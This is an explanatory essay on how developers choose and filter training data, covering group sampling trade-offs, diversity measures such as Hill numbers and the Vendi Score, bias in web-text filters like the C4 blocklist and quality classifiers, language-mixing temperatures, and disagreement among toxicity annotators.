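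Cai, Encarnacion and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Sampling Strategies to Construct Equitable Training Datasets*, describe a more extreme problem with aiming for equality. If a model's performance for three groups could be either (1, 1, 1) or (2, 3, 4), a developer who cares enough about equality would choose the first, which is worse for every group. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection. Cai and colleagues discuss, as one solution, adding up the logarithms of the groups' performance, so that a gain counts for more when the group is doing badly but an improvement for every group always raises the total. The developer then has to decide that logarithms give the right amount of extra weight to worse-off groups.

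Their own method lets the developer give each group a weight, then calculates the best way to spend the budget. Their example is software that detects deforestation in satellite images of four countries, A, B, C and D. The budget is 1,000, and labelling an image costs 2 in C and 1 elsewhere. An image from another country is worth 30% as much as a local one, except in B, where local images are worth only half the usual amount.

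| Plan | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers of images | 19.5 | 16.7 | 19.5 | 19.5 |
| Equal performance | 18.8 | 18.8 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Highest average, all countries weighted equally | 25.5 | 17.3 | 17.3 | 25.5 |
| Highest average, with D weighted 1.5 | 20.0 | 17.3 | 17.3 | 30.0 |

Higher figures mean better performance. To get the highest average with equal weights, the developer buys 500 images each from A and D and none from B and C. Country B still does slightly better than it would with equal numbers of images from each country, because the money buys more useful images elsewhere, but C does worse. If the developer gives D more weight, perhaps because its government is better at acting on the results, about 860 of the 1,000 images should come from D. The calculation is conditionally neutral, because the developer has to supply the weights.

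### How reliable are the predictions?

All these figures depend on knowing how quickly errors fall. The square-root rule fits the pictures of animals and vehicles quite well. Rolf and colleagues estimated exponents of 0.47 and 0.54 for them, and each group's error depended almost entirely on its own pictures. For the skin lesions, the exponents were only 0.20 and 0.13. Pictures of older patients also improved results for younger ones, but there was little benefit in the other direction.

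A developer could try to estimate the curves from a small pilot sample. Rolf and colleagues simulated this with 2,500 reviews of history books and 2,500 of fantasy books, to find the mixture that would minimize error for the worse-served genre. On average, the recommended mixtures did better on this measure than equal or proportional shares. But the recommendations were unstable. For a planned dataset of 40,000 reviews, the recommended share for one genre ranged from almost nothing to 82% across ten pilot samples. Rolf and colleagues advise treating such an estimate as one signal among many.

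*When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) describes experiments that further train an already trained model on datasets with different mixtures of groups and measure how much its performance on each group changes. Existing explanations, including the idea that an under-represented group will benefit from a larger share, did not reliably predict the results. The paper instead tries to predict the changes from how clearly the model separates the groups in its internal representation of the data. If a model does equally well on women whether they make up none or all of the extra training data, the developer has no accuracy-based reason to prefer a particular share. The developer would have to test this, and might still want a certain share for other reasons.

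### Can developers simply collect more of everything?

The two-group example involves trade-offs because the dataset has a fixed size. An obvious reply is that developers should collect many more examples from everyone instead of dividing up 10,000.

Sometimes this works. With a million examples in the same proportions as the users, the error rates would be 0.3% for the large group and 0.9% for the small one. The small group's error rate would still be three times as high, but hardly anyone would mind a difference of 0.6 percentage points in a program that sorts holiday photographs. The choice also becomes unnecessary if the groups don't differ in any way that matters for the task. In the model of Rolf and colleagues, $\sigma_g$ is then zero for every group, and all mixtures are equally good.

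Even so, collecting more of everything is an expensive way to help a small group. In the first version of the example, the small group needs 9,000 examples to reach the 3.2% error rate that the large group has when the data match the users. Getting there takes 80,000 more examples if the developer keeps the proportions fixed, but only 8,000 if the developer collects from the small group alone. At FHIBE's cost of roughly $30 for each picture kept, the first plan would cost $2.4 million and the second $240,000. The cheaper plan also lets the large group keep its 9,000 examples. This is probably the best form of the reply, and it removes much of the conflict between groups whenever the budget can grow. The developer still has to decide that the $240,000 should go to this group rather than another.

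More data doesn't always help, however. If the remaining errors come from $\delta_g$, for instance because a photograph doesn't show enough to tell a harmless mole from a dangerous one, no number of similar photographs will remove them. Extra data can even do damage. Of 16,965 skin images available to Rolf and colleagues, 7,401 came from a single study that contained only benign lesions. Leaving that study out raised the model's score on images from the other studies from 0.890 to 0.905. (The score is the chance that the model ranks a random malignant lesion above a random benign one.)

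Some groups also have few members to ask, or members who would rather not take part. Chasalow and Levy point out that collecting data about people gives governments and companies power over them, and that the burden can fall on those least able to refuse. In 2019 researchers held a workshop on the subject called "Please Don't Include Us".

Collecting more data helps least when a system's output reflects each group's share of the data. An image generator trained on ten thousand pictures of chief executives, 45% of them women, learns from the same proportions as one trained on a thousand. Image search has the same problem. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga compare it to a dictionary, which doesn't define "surgeon" as a man, however many surgeons are men. People might expect a search for "surgeon" to be just as unaffected by the profession's actual make-up, which favours equal shares. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga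 add that normic diversity becomes more relevant because search results shape what people believe.

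## Can a measure of diversity settle the question?

Blau's index gave each dataset in the example of four ethnic groups a single number. If developers could agree on such a measure, they could compare datasets without arguing about which looks more diverse. Ecologists have worked on how to measure diversity for decades, and machine-learning researchers have borrowed their most general formula.

### Counting the effective number of groups

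The ecologist Mark Hill published the formula in 1973, and its values are now called Hill numbers. If $p_i$ is the share of group *i*, the Hill number of order *q* is

$$D = \left(\sum_i p_i^{\,q}\right)^{1/(1-q)}$$

*D* is an "effective number" of groups. A dataset with *D* = 4 is as diverse as one with four equally common groups.

The developer chooses *q*, and a higher *q* gives rare groups less weight. At *q* = 0, every group counts equally, whatever its size, so *D* is the number of groups. At *q* = 1, the exponent would require dividing by zero, so people use the formula's limit, which is the exponential of the Shannon entropy, $\exp(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i)$. Groups then count in proportion to their size. At *q* = 2, *D* is $1/\sum_i p_i^2$, and large groups dominate. This value can be computed from Blau's index as *D* = 1/(1 − index).

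Suppose dataset A has one group with 91% of the pictures and nine groups with 1% each, while dataset B has three equal groups.

| | *q* = 0 | *q* = 1 | *q* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset A | 10 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Dataset B | 3 | 3 | 3 |

A is more diverse than B if *q* is below about 0.57, and less diverse if *q* is above that. *Entropy and diversity* (Leinster, 2020) makes the same point with two communities of birds and concludes that "No single viewpoint is right or wrong." For example, there are eight species of great ape, but 99.99% of all great apes are human, so an ecologist could reasonably report either eight species or effectively one.

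The developer's purpose can help to choose *q*. Someone checking whether face software fails completely on any group needs at least a few pictures of each, which favours A and a low *q*. Someone training an image generator might care more about what users will usually see. Two pictures drawn at random from A come from the same group 83% of the time, which gives that developer a reason to use *q* = 2 and prefer B.

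Some mathematicians think that one value of *q* is special. *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* (2019) cites a proof that *q* = 1 gives the only measure that meets a list of basic requirements and also lets people split total diversity into independent within-group and between-group parts. That is a good reason to use *q* = 1 to measure how much of a dataset's diversity lies between countries and how much within them. But a developer who only wants to make sure that no group is missing doesn't need the split. Leinster proves a different theorem, in which a list of natural properties identifies the whole family of Hill numbers but no particular value of *q*.

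The result also depends on the list of groups. If the developer of A records the nine small groups as "other", A has two groups with shares of 91% and 9%. Its score at *q* = 0 falls from 10 to 2, and B scores higher at every *q*. Like Blau's index, a Hill number doesn't depend on which group is largest, so anyone who uses one has already chosen egalitarian diversity over the representative and normic kinds.

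### The Vendi Score

Hill numbers require someone to sort the data into groups, and they treat any two groups as completely different. *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) introduced a measure that replaces the groups with a similarity function, a rule that scores how alike any two items are, usually from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical).

Take three portraits of people from three different regions, all photographed in the same studio. Suppose the rule gives half a point for the same region and half a point for the same setting. Each portrait has a similarity of 1 with itself and 0.5 with the other two, so the similarity matrix is

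$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 1 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The next step is to divide every entry by the number of items, which is 3, and find the eigenvalues of the result. Eigenvalues are numbers that describe how a matrix breaks down into independent components. Here they are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. Roughly speaking, the 2/3 comes from what the portraits have in common and the other two from how they differ. The eigenvalues of such a matrix are never negative and always add up to 1, so one can treat them like the shares of groups. The Vendi Score is the exponential of their entropy:

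$$\text{VS} = \exp\left(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\right) = \exp(0.87) \approx 2.4$$

The three portraits are about as diverse as 2.4 completely different ones. If the similarity function gave 1 to pairs from the same group and 0 to all other pairs, the eigenvalues would be the group shares and the score would be the Hill number for *q* = 1. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the method to other values of *q*, so a developer can choose both *q* and the similarity function.

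Now compare these portraits with three pictures of people from a single region, taken in a studio, a kitchen and a field.

| What counts as similar | Three regions, one setting | One region, three settings |
|---|---|---|
| Same region only | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Region 0.8, setting 0.2 | 2.9 | 1.6 |
| Region 0.5, setting 0.5 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Same setting only | 1.0 | 3.0 |

The calculation is the same in every row. Only the similarity function has changed, and it decides which set wins.

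Developers rarely write such a rule by hand. They usually run the data through another trained model, which turns each picture or text into a list of numbers called an embedding, and then measure how close the embeddings are. The result then depends on which differences that model learned to detect. Friedman and Dieng scored the diversity of each of the 100 categories in CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures. When they compared raw pixels, categories like "aquarium fish" scored highest because the pictures vary in colour, brightness and orientation, while categories like "cockroach" scored lowest because many of the pictures have similar white backgrounds. When they used embeddings from Inception, a model trained to classify pictures, the order changed, and they found the new scores harder to interpret. They warn that a badly chosen way of measuring similarity can itself introduce bias.

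The choice matters for medical data too. In *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models*, Sourget, Claßen and colleagues (2026) calculated three versions of the Vendi Score for a Spanish collection of chest X-rays and four subsets of it. The subset with only female patients was the most diverse when the score used pixels, the whole collection when it used the direction of edges in the image, and the subset from one brand of scanner when it used Inception embeddings (6.07, against 5.24 for the whole collection). Models trained on the scanner subset were much worse at finding collapsed lungs than models trained on everything (0.65 against 0.80, where guessing gets 0.5). Across the five sets, the Vendi Scores correlated little with how well the trained models did. The study shows that a high score doesn't guarantee useful data, but it is weak evidence about diversity measures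 in general, because it compared only five sets and some contained few cases of the disease.

Sourget and colleagues also asked a radiology resident what makes a collection of chest X-rays diverse. The resident named the scanner first and did not initially mention the patients' demographics. Someone worried about unequal care would probably have started with demographics.

### Better measures

Better mathematics can fix some of these problems. In *Measuring Diversity*, Mironov and Prokhorenkova (2024) propose three requirements for a good measure: it should rise when items move further apart, fall when a duplicate replaces a distinct item, and not jump when distances change slightly. None of the 14 existing measures they examined meets all three. In their example, the Vendi Score falls from 1.941 to 1.916 when one of three points moves away from the other two.

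Average distance between items, a popular measure, does worse. For points in a square, it is highest when all of them are in the corners. A set of faces split evenly between the lightest and darkest of six skin types would score higher than a set with equal numbers of all six. If the types are one step apart, two random faces differ by an average of 2.5 steps in the first set and 1.9 in the second. Few people who want diverse faces would accept that ranking, whatever their politics, so we can reject some measures on technical grounds alone.

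Mironov and Prokhorenkova built two measures that meet their requirements, but both take too long to compute for large datasets. Ban, Roh and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Kernel Diversity*, found one that meets them for points in ordinary (Euclidean) space, and a fast way to approximate it. For two points at a distance *r*, their measure is

$$D = 1 + \frac{r}{\sqrt{r^2 + 4\sigma^2}}$$

where σ sets the distance at which points start to count as distinct. Two points at a distance of 1 have a diversity of 1.98 if σ is 0.1, 1.45 if σ is 1 and 1.05 if σ is 10. The user has to decide whether they are effectively two things or one. The three requirements don't settle that.

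The largest comparison so far found something similar for text. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) separates three components of diversity: variety (the number of categories), balance (how evenly the items are spread over them) and disparity (how different the categories are). Su and colleagues built series of datasets in which only one component changed, for example from 10 Wikipedia topics to 50, and checked whether each of 21 measures ranked the datasets correctly. No measure responded to one component alone. Average distance, the most common choice, did about half as well on real sentences as on simulated data. The results also varied with the embedding model, and one trained on writing style could not track diversity of meaning at all. Su and colleagues advise developers to decide which component they care about before choosing a measure.

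Researchers who design these measures don't generally claim to settle questions of fairness with them. *PLDiv* (2026), which introduces another, states that its score doesn't measure fairness, demographic representation or the social value of individual examples.

### What dataset makers do

Most dataset makers call their data diverse without explaining what they mean, which is a more basic problem. Zhao and colleagues surveyed 135 image and text datasets, published up to September 2022, whose makers presented them as more diverse. The makers of only 52.9% explicitly justified the need for diverse data. For 48.5%, the makers tested a model on the dataset as a form of evaluation, but a model can do well by learning a shortcut. In one set of questions about pictures, a program could score highly by answering "yes" whenever a question began "Do you see a", without using the picture.

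Zhao and colleagues recommend borrowing from measurement theory, which social scientists use to measure things they can't observe directly, such as self-esteem. The first step is to define the concept, and the second is to operationalise it, or choose something observable to stand for it. Datasets with the same aim can differ at the second step. Two datasets of street and crowd scenes both claim diverse weather, but one has nine categories of weather and the other has three.

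The last step is to test the measurement for reliability and validity. A reliable method gives consistent results. A developer can check this by having several people label the same picture, or by scraping the web again later and checking whether the mixture is the same. A valid method measures what it is supposed to, so its results should agree with other measures of the same thing and should not depend on unrelated factors.

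They apply these steps to Segment Anything, a dataset of 11 million photographs in which a program has outlined 1.1 billion objects. Its makers wanted variety in the countries shown, the countries' income levels, and the size, shape and number of objects. They defined the complexity of a shape as

$$1 - \frac{\text{area of the object}}{\text{area of the smallest convex shape around it}}$$

so a disc scores 0 and a star that fills half of its surrounding shape scores 0.5. For the country, they used a program that looks for place names in captions, which could confuse Georgia the country with Georgia the American state.

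Zhao and colleagues praise the clear definitions and the comparison with older datasets, which shows that Segment Anything has more variety in the size and number of outlines. But the makers didn't check whether the geographical variety shows up in the objects themselves, and sorting by country hides differences within countries. Someone could test both points and correct the dataset. Tests can't settle whether a developer with a limited budget should add more countries or, for example, more pictures of poor districts in the countries already covered, because that depends on whom the developer wants the software to work for.

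### The case for measuring anyway

A defender of measurement can accept all of this. Somebody has to choose *q*, the groups and the similarity function, but once they state their choices, other people can compare datasets by the same rule and object to it. A developer who just calls a dataset "diverse" has made the same choices without stating them.

Nguyen and Ploeger (2025), in *We Need to Measure Data Diversity in NLP*, argue along these lines for language data (NLP is natural language processing). They cite a test set that its makers said covered "a diverse range of text genres" but later researchers called "hardly diverse". If the makers had counted the genres and given each one's share, the critics could have disputed the list or the shares. Nguyen and Ploeger also point out that asking whether more data means more diversity may combine two questions, since more data usually adds categories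 but needn't improve the balance between them. They want researchers to measure social differences too, such as dialect and who wrote or labelled the texts, because software trained mostly on standard language often works worse for people who speak differently.

Measurement can also show that some choices don't matter. A dataset with ten equal groups scores at least as high as dataset A at every *q*, so people who disagree about *q* can still agree on which is more diverse. Leinster describes a more surprising result for a version of the Hill numbers that takes similarity into account. Once the similarities are fixed, there is always a mixture that is the most diverse at every *q*, although the choice of *q* can still change how two datasets rank if both fall short of that maximum.

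But the target does change with the similarities. Suppose a developer collects recordings of three dialects, two of which are somewhat alike. If their similarity is *s* and the third dialect has nothing in common with either, the most diverse mixture gives the third dialect a share of

$$\frac{1+s}{3+s}$$

This is 33% if the first two count as completely different (*s* = 0), 43% if *s* = 0.5, and 50% if they count as the same dialect. Su and colleagues note that the boundaries between dialects are often unclear. Linguists can measure how many words and sounds two dialects share, but whether the differences justify separate recordings depends partly on what the speakers are owed.

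Stating a metric opens the judgement to criticism but does not replace it. Nguyen and Ploeger warn against blindly optimising a diversity score, since the most varied texts may be irrelevant to the task, and Friedman and Dieng admit that random noise can get a high Vendi Score. Scores based on embeddings measure how similar the items are but not what is missing. If an embedding model was trained on little text in some dialect and places all the dialect's sentences close together, a developer who selects data by the score may discard most of them as near-duplicates.

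### Writing the choice down

People can criticise a choice only if they can find it, and the obvious place to record it is the dataset's documentation. Timnit Gebru and others proposed a format that is now common, the datasheet, which is a set of standard questions about why and how a dataset was made. For a diversity claim, a useful entry would name the groups, the reference population if there is one, the measure and its settings, and any embedding model, with a reason for each. It would also list the differences that the makers considered but left out.

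Many datasets are not documented this well. Zhao and colleagues found that 13 of 21 datasets collected in real-world settings did not give information such as where and when the data was captured and who collected it. Papers on scraped datasets often omitted the search terms. One reason is that only 40 of the 135 papers were mainly about a dataset. The rest also presented a new model, task or algorithm, which left less room to describe the data. Another reason is that documentation takes a lot of work and earns researchers little credit. A company that hires another firm to collect its data may not know how that firm recruited people. The Segment Anything team published a datasheet, but not the instructions photographers received about varying the objects and locations.

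Good documentation can be short. iNat2021, a collection of pictures of animals, plants and fungi, includes only species that "enough" people had observed "enough" times in a year, and its documentation describes the definition of "enough" as arbitrary. A biologist who studies rare orchids can tell from this that the dataset probably won't help much.

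## Whose standards do data filters and human labels apply?

The makers of iNat2021 could describe their cut-off because they had set it themselves. Training a language model to predict the next word takes more text than anyone could read, so developers leave most of the selection to filtering programs and pay people to label examples where a program seems too crude. Whoever builds a filter or writes the labelling instructions sets a standard of correctness, and developers often reuse standards set for another purpose.

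### From web crawl to training set

Many training sets begin with Common Crawl, a monthly snapshot of the web that a non-profit organisation publishes. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) is an audit of C4, which Google researchers made from the snapshot of April 2019. The English pages in that snapshot contained 1.4 trillion tokens (words and punctuation marks), and C4 has 156 billion, about 11% of them. Developers of such datasets usually take most of these steps, though the order varies:

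| Step | What developers do | What they have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Crawl | Download web pages | Which sites to visit |
| Language detection | Estimate the chance that a page is in English | How high the chance must be |
| Simple rules | Drop pages that look broken | What a proper page looks like |
| Blocklist | Drop every page that contains a listed word | Which words to list |
| Quality classifier | Score pages by their resemblance to chosen texts | Which texts to choose, and how many pages to keep |
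| Deduplication | Remove copies | How alike two pages must be to count as copies |
| Mixing | Combine sources or languages | How large a share each one gets |

Some of these decisions are easy. C4's builders dropped pages with "Lorem ipsum" placeholder text, which hardly anyone would want a model to learn from. It is less obvious that they should have deleted every line without closing punctuation and every page with fewer than five sentences, since these rules tend to remove poems and price lists. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) reports that C4's builders kept a page only if a detector was at least 99% sure that it was in English, whereas Meta accepted 50% from a different detector for its LLaMA model.

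The crawl is already skewed towards the United States. Computers there hosted 51% of the C4 pages that Dodge and colleagues sampled. India hosted 3.4% as many pages as the United States, and Nigeria 0.03% as many, though both countries have tens of millions of English speakers. Hosting is only a rough guide to where writers live, since many websites are hosted abroad.

### The C4 blocklist

C4's builders removed every page containing a word from the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words", which was compiled to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions. Dodge and colleagues compared the pages before and after this step, using a program that guesses which variety of English a text is in. The blocklist had removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. When they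 sorted a sample of 100,000 removed pages by topic, only 31% fell into mainly sexual topics. The rest included pages about medicine, science, law and politics.

The 42% figure is uncertain because the dialect program, which was trained on 60 million tweets and census data about where they were posted, often makes mistakes on web pages. For *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025), three speakers of African American English read C4 texts that the program had assigned to their variety. They found features of it in 45% of the texts where the program's confidence was 50–60%, but in only 23% where it was above 90%. Many of the texts without these features were lists of search terms or rappers' names. The figure is therefore a better guide to pages that share vocabulary with those tweets than to pages by Black authors. However, Deas and colleagues also used a second program that detects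 grammatical features, such as leaving out "is" in "he running", and every feature they tracked was rarer after the blocklist was applied.

The blocklist partly worked, since the three readers judged more of the texts inappropriate or stereotyping in the version of C4 without it. Removing a page of medical advice because it contains the word "sex" is an error even by the standard of the blocklist's users, who wanted to remove offensive language. A better detector would fix that error, but it wouldn't settle what to do with a song that uses a racial slur as a friendly greeting. Dodge and colleagues point out that people find such a word less offensive from a Black speaker than from a White one, so someone has to decide whose reaction counts.

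### Quality as resemblance

A quality classifier learns to tell a set of reference texts from ordinary web pages. For GPT-3, released in 2020, OpenAI used Wikipedia, books and pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. An ideal classifier of this kind gives page *x* the score

$$s(x) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x) + p_{\text{web}}(x)}$$

where $p_{\text{ref}}(x)$ is how likely such a page is among the reference texts and $p_{\text{web}}(x)$ is how likely it is in the crawl. A page three times as likely among the reference texts scores 0.75. The formula contains no term for truth or usefulness, so the score reflects these only as far as the reference texts differ from the web in those respects.

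Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt the GPT-3 filter and used it to score 910,000 articles from the student newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. Newspapers from larger schools, and from richer, more urban and better-educated areas, got higher scores, but each effect was modest. The average score was one point higher for each 17-percentage-point increase in the share of local adults with a degree, and for each doubling of house prices. All the school and neighbourhood traits together explained 14% of the variation between schools. Subject matter made a far larger difference. Among opinion pieces, one entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher on average than one about food.

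The scores also didn't match other measures of quality. Articles from unreliable news sites scored as well as articles from reliable ones. For essays by learners of English, the topic predicted the score much better than the examiner's mark did. Plays and poetry that had won a Pulitzer Prize scored lower than fan fiction. Gururangan and colleagues don't treat any of these measures as the true one, because examiners and prize juries have biases of their own.

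Lucy and colleagues tested ten quality and language filters on 10.3 million websites whose owners describe themselves on an "about" page. A filter's reference texts largely determined whose pages scored well. A filter built on pages linked from Reddit gave high scores to the pages of game developers and data scientists, while one built on Wikipedia alone gave them to those of sopranos and composers. Using a GPT-3-style filter to discard the lowest-scoring 10% of pages would remove 33% of home inspectors' pages. The language filters' removal rates varied by region, and one filter was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page linked with Eastern Asia as one linked with Northern Europe, partly because some of the Asian pages mixed English with another language.

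Some of Lucy and colleagues' results contradict the simple view that filters favour wealth and polished writing. Nearly every filter removed more of the organisations' pages than of the individuals', even on the same topic, although the researchers had expected organisations to do better because they can pay editors. They also found no significant link between a country's scores and its GDP. People in more prestigious occupations scored higher, but the relationship was small.

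### Filtering pictures by their captions

For images, developers often use a CLIP model to measure how well a picture matches its caption. The makers of DataComp, a public benchmark for building image-caption datasets, kept the best-matching 30% of pairs. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) repeated this step on 12.8 million pairs. English captions passed 48% of the time, as expected, since CLIP was trained on English captions. Captions with words such as "lesbian" or "transgender" passed less often than those with other identity words.

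In a sample of pictures with a single face, an automatic classifier found 42% more men than women before filtering and 64% more afterwards. Hong and colleagues call this "exclusion amplification", because the filter removed a larger share of a group that was already smaller. But pictures of people their method classed as Black passed more often than pictures of people it classed as White, who were the large majority. They also caution that pass rates may differ because some websites have more careful captions, so the difference doesn't show that CLIP itself is responding to the people in the pictures.

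### Filters in 2025 and 2026

Developers now often define quality in a written instruction. To make FineWeb-Edu, Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, had a language model grade web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, then trained a much smaller model to imitate the grades. This may favour much the same pages as selecting for resemblance to Wikipedia. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) used a model to rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia while keeping the information the same. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49. Depending on which of three classifiers did the grading, between 5% and 7% of the pages rose from a score of 2 or lower to at least the pass mark of 3.

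Part of the problem is the grades the small models imitate. When human raters applied the same written criteria to 100 documents, their scores averaged 0.77 points below the language model's. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz picked documents whose scores changed a lot after rewriting, so the gap may be smaller for ordinary pages.

Newer filters still treat dialects differently. Deas and colleagues tested 16 automatic filters for language, toxicity and quality, and 13 were more likely to remove texts classed as African American English than texts classed as White mainstream English. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as a reference, though one might expect that to widen the gap. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on English language models and tested the filters described in them. The filters reduced harmful text but also left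 vulnerable groups more underrepresented.

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, June 2026) audited four toxicity filters, starting with 72,659 sentences that at least one of them had flagged. A list of sexual words, which the makers of C4 had also used, accounted for most of the difference between groups. It flagged 77% of the sentences that mentioned transgender people, compared with 49% for cisgender people, and 61% of those that mentioned women, compared with 47% for men. A list of slurs showed the opposite pattern for transgender people, because it contained few words aimed at them. Developers who swap one blocklist for another therefore change which groups lose text.

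Two linguistics students then read 500 sentences and said they would keep 88.5% of what the filters had flagged, including a description of how doctors scrape a wart to examine it. The percentage is probably too high for flagged text in general, since Stranisci and colleagues deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed. The students' reasons are more informative than the figure. They wanted to remove some advertisements for sex work because the text treated women as goods, but keep others because sex workers would otherwise disappear from the data. Both concerns are reasonable, and no measurement of the sentences would show which should take priority.

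### The case for filtering

Developers have good reasons not to train on the raw web. Much of it is menus, privacy policies, spam, pornography and abuse, and every page costs money to process. The survey *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026) links factual errors, bad grammar and broken formatting in training data to false statements and incoherent answers from models, though it also cites evidence that a little noise can make models more robust at step-by-step reasoning.

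The best evidence comes from experiments that vary only the filter. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, trained small language models on web text, using filters that differed in strictness and in their reference texts. With most sets of reference texts, models trained on more strictly filtered text answered more school science questions correctly. The filter that worked best used the science questions themselves as its reference texts. This improvement is a reason to filter for anyone who wants a model to answer such questions.

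The same experiments suggest that the word "quality" overstates what the classifiers detect. Nait Saada and colleagues reasoned that if some documents are truly better, a model trained on them should do better even on messy text, because clean text is easier to learn from. That held when they mixed clean documents with deliberately dirty ones, but not for the documents that a classifier had ranked highly. They conclude that the classifier's scores are closer to a measure of style or subject. The objection from plain errors therefore applies to garbled text, but not to a developer's preference for news reports over home inspectors' websites.

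Developers usually make such choices using benchmarks, which are standard tests for models. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the makers of DCLM, a large open dataset, adopted their classifier because it led to higher scores on general tests such as MMLU, a set of exam questions. Benchmarks can distinguish between definitions of quality that sound equally good. In a comparison on German text, *Assessing the Role of Data Quality in Training Bilingual Language Models* (2025) found that filtering by DCLM's definition raised scores, while filtering by FineWeb-Edu's did no better than leaving the text unfiltered.

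Experiments can test whether a filter raises a model's benchmark scores, and the evidence often favours filtering. But whether those scores measure what matters depends on whom the model is for. Deas and colleagues note that common benchmarks are unlikely to contain African American English, so removing all of it from the training data might not lower a model's scores. *FineWeb-CLaR* (2026) compared the web text available on cultural topics with the available benchmarks, region by region. The amount of text differed between regions by a factor of more than 100. For 21% of the combinations of region and topic, there was no benchmark, so if a developer filtered out that text, benchmark scores would not reveal the loss.

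Even where tests exist, their results can conflict. Stranisci and colleagues cite research showing that models trained without toxic text produce less of it but do worse on benchmarks. An experiment can measure both effects, but someone still has to decide how large a drop in benchmark scores to accept for a less toxic model.

### How much of each language?

After filtering, the developer of a multilingual model has to mix the languages. The standard method, temperature sampling, gives a language with *n* tokens of text a share of the training data proportional to a power of *n*:

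$$\text{share} \propto n^{\alpha}$$

The "temperature" is 1/α. Suppose one language has 99 billion tokens and another has 1 billion, and the developer trains on 100 billion in total.

| α | Share of the large language | Share of the small language | Times the model sees each small-language page |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 1% | 1 |
| 0.3 | 80% | 20% | 20 |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50 |

For α = 0.3, the small language's share is $0.01^{0.3} / (0.01^{0.3} + 0.99^{0.3})$, or about 20%. Setting α to 1 keeps the proportions of the filtered web, and setting it to 0 gives every language the same share. Facebook used 0.3 for XLM-R, while Google had used 0.7 for multilingual BERT.

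The repetition shown in the last column is the main technical argument against a low α. In 2023 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found that a model learns nearly as much from repeated text as from new text for up to about four passes, after which the benefit fades. If a developer took four passes as the limit, the small language would get 4%, which corresponds to an α of about 0.69. But this limit only marks the point where repetition becomes wasteful. A developer might accept the waste if the small language has 50 million speakers with no other usable model, or might pay people to write or digitise more text.

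A developer can choose α by training several models and keeping the one with the best average score, but must still decide how much each language counts in that average. Weighting languages equally counts Icelandic as much as Hindi, while weighting them by number of speakers counts Hindi more than a thousand times as much.

### Ten annotators and one label

Developers usually train toxicity filters on comments that people have labelled toxic or harmless. Because annotators disagree, developers typically ask several about each comment and keep the majority's answer.

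Suppose ten annotators read a comment that contains a veiled insult to an ethnic minority. Two belong to that minority and mark it as toxic. The other eight see nothing wrong, so the majority label is "harmless". A model trained on that label can't distinguish the comment from one that all ten found harmless. If this happens with a thousand such comments, the model learns that this kind of insult is acceptable.

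There is still a strong case for majority voting when annotators make mistakes. Suppose annotators are asked whether a photograph shows a dog, and each independently answers correctly 80% of the time. The second column of the table shows how often the majority is right. The third column is for a case where 20% of the developer's annotator pool belongs to the insulted group, and everyone in that group, but nobody else, would mark the comment as toxic.

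| Annotators per item | Majority is right about the dog | Majority marks the comment as toxic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 20% |
| 3 | 90% | 10% |
| 11 | 99% | 1% |

Taking a majority vote among annotators removes the less common answer, whether it comes from carelessness or from a different view of the world. Adding annotators makes the label more reliable, but not a more valid measure of whether a comment insults anyone.

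A developer can find out which situation applies. People who clicked the wrong button will mostly change their answer if asked again, and careless annotators fail easy test questions. If the dissenters give the same answer twice and come mainly from one group, carelessness probably doesn't explain the disagreement. They may have recognised a coded insult that the others missed, which would make the majority label wrong. Or everyone may understand the comment but disagree about how much offence is acceptable, in which case more evidence about the comment won't produce a correct label.

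### How annotators' backgrounds change the labels

Experiments show that such differences are common. In 2022 Maarten Sap and colleagues published two studies, with 641 and 173 participants, of how people's identities and beliefs relate to their ratings of online posts. Conservative participants, and those who agreed more with racist statements, were less likely to rate anti-Black posts as toxic and more likely to rate posts in African American English as toxic. Gururangan and colleagues cite this research for the finding that scores from Perspective, Google's widely used toxicity detector, matched the attitudes of conservative White women in particular.

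Giving annotators more context can help. In a 2019 experiment, Sap and colleagues told some annotators that a tweet was probably in African American English. Those annotators were significantly less likely to call it offensive than annotators who saw only the text. This suggests that some labels made without that context resulted from misunderstandings, which a developer could correct without taking sides on what counts as offensive.

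The DICES dataset, which Lora Aroyo and colleagues at Google released in 2023, lets researchers study how people disagree about the safety of chatbot conversations. Most datasets have three to five labels per item, too few to compare groups. In one part of DICES, 123 Americans of varied age, gender and ethnicity each rated the same 350 conversations. The other part has 990 conversations with 60 to 70 ratings each, from people in the United States and India. Christopher Homan and colleagues analysed both parts and found that ethnicity and gender had strong combined effects on the ratings, particularly among South Asian and East Asian women. As with the face datasets, balancing each trait separately may therefore not be enough.

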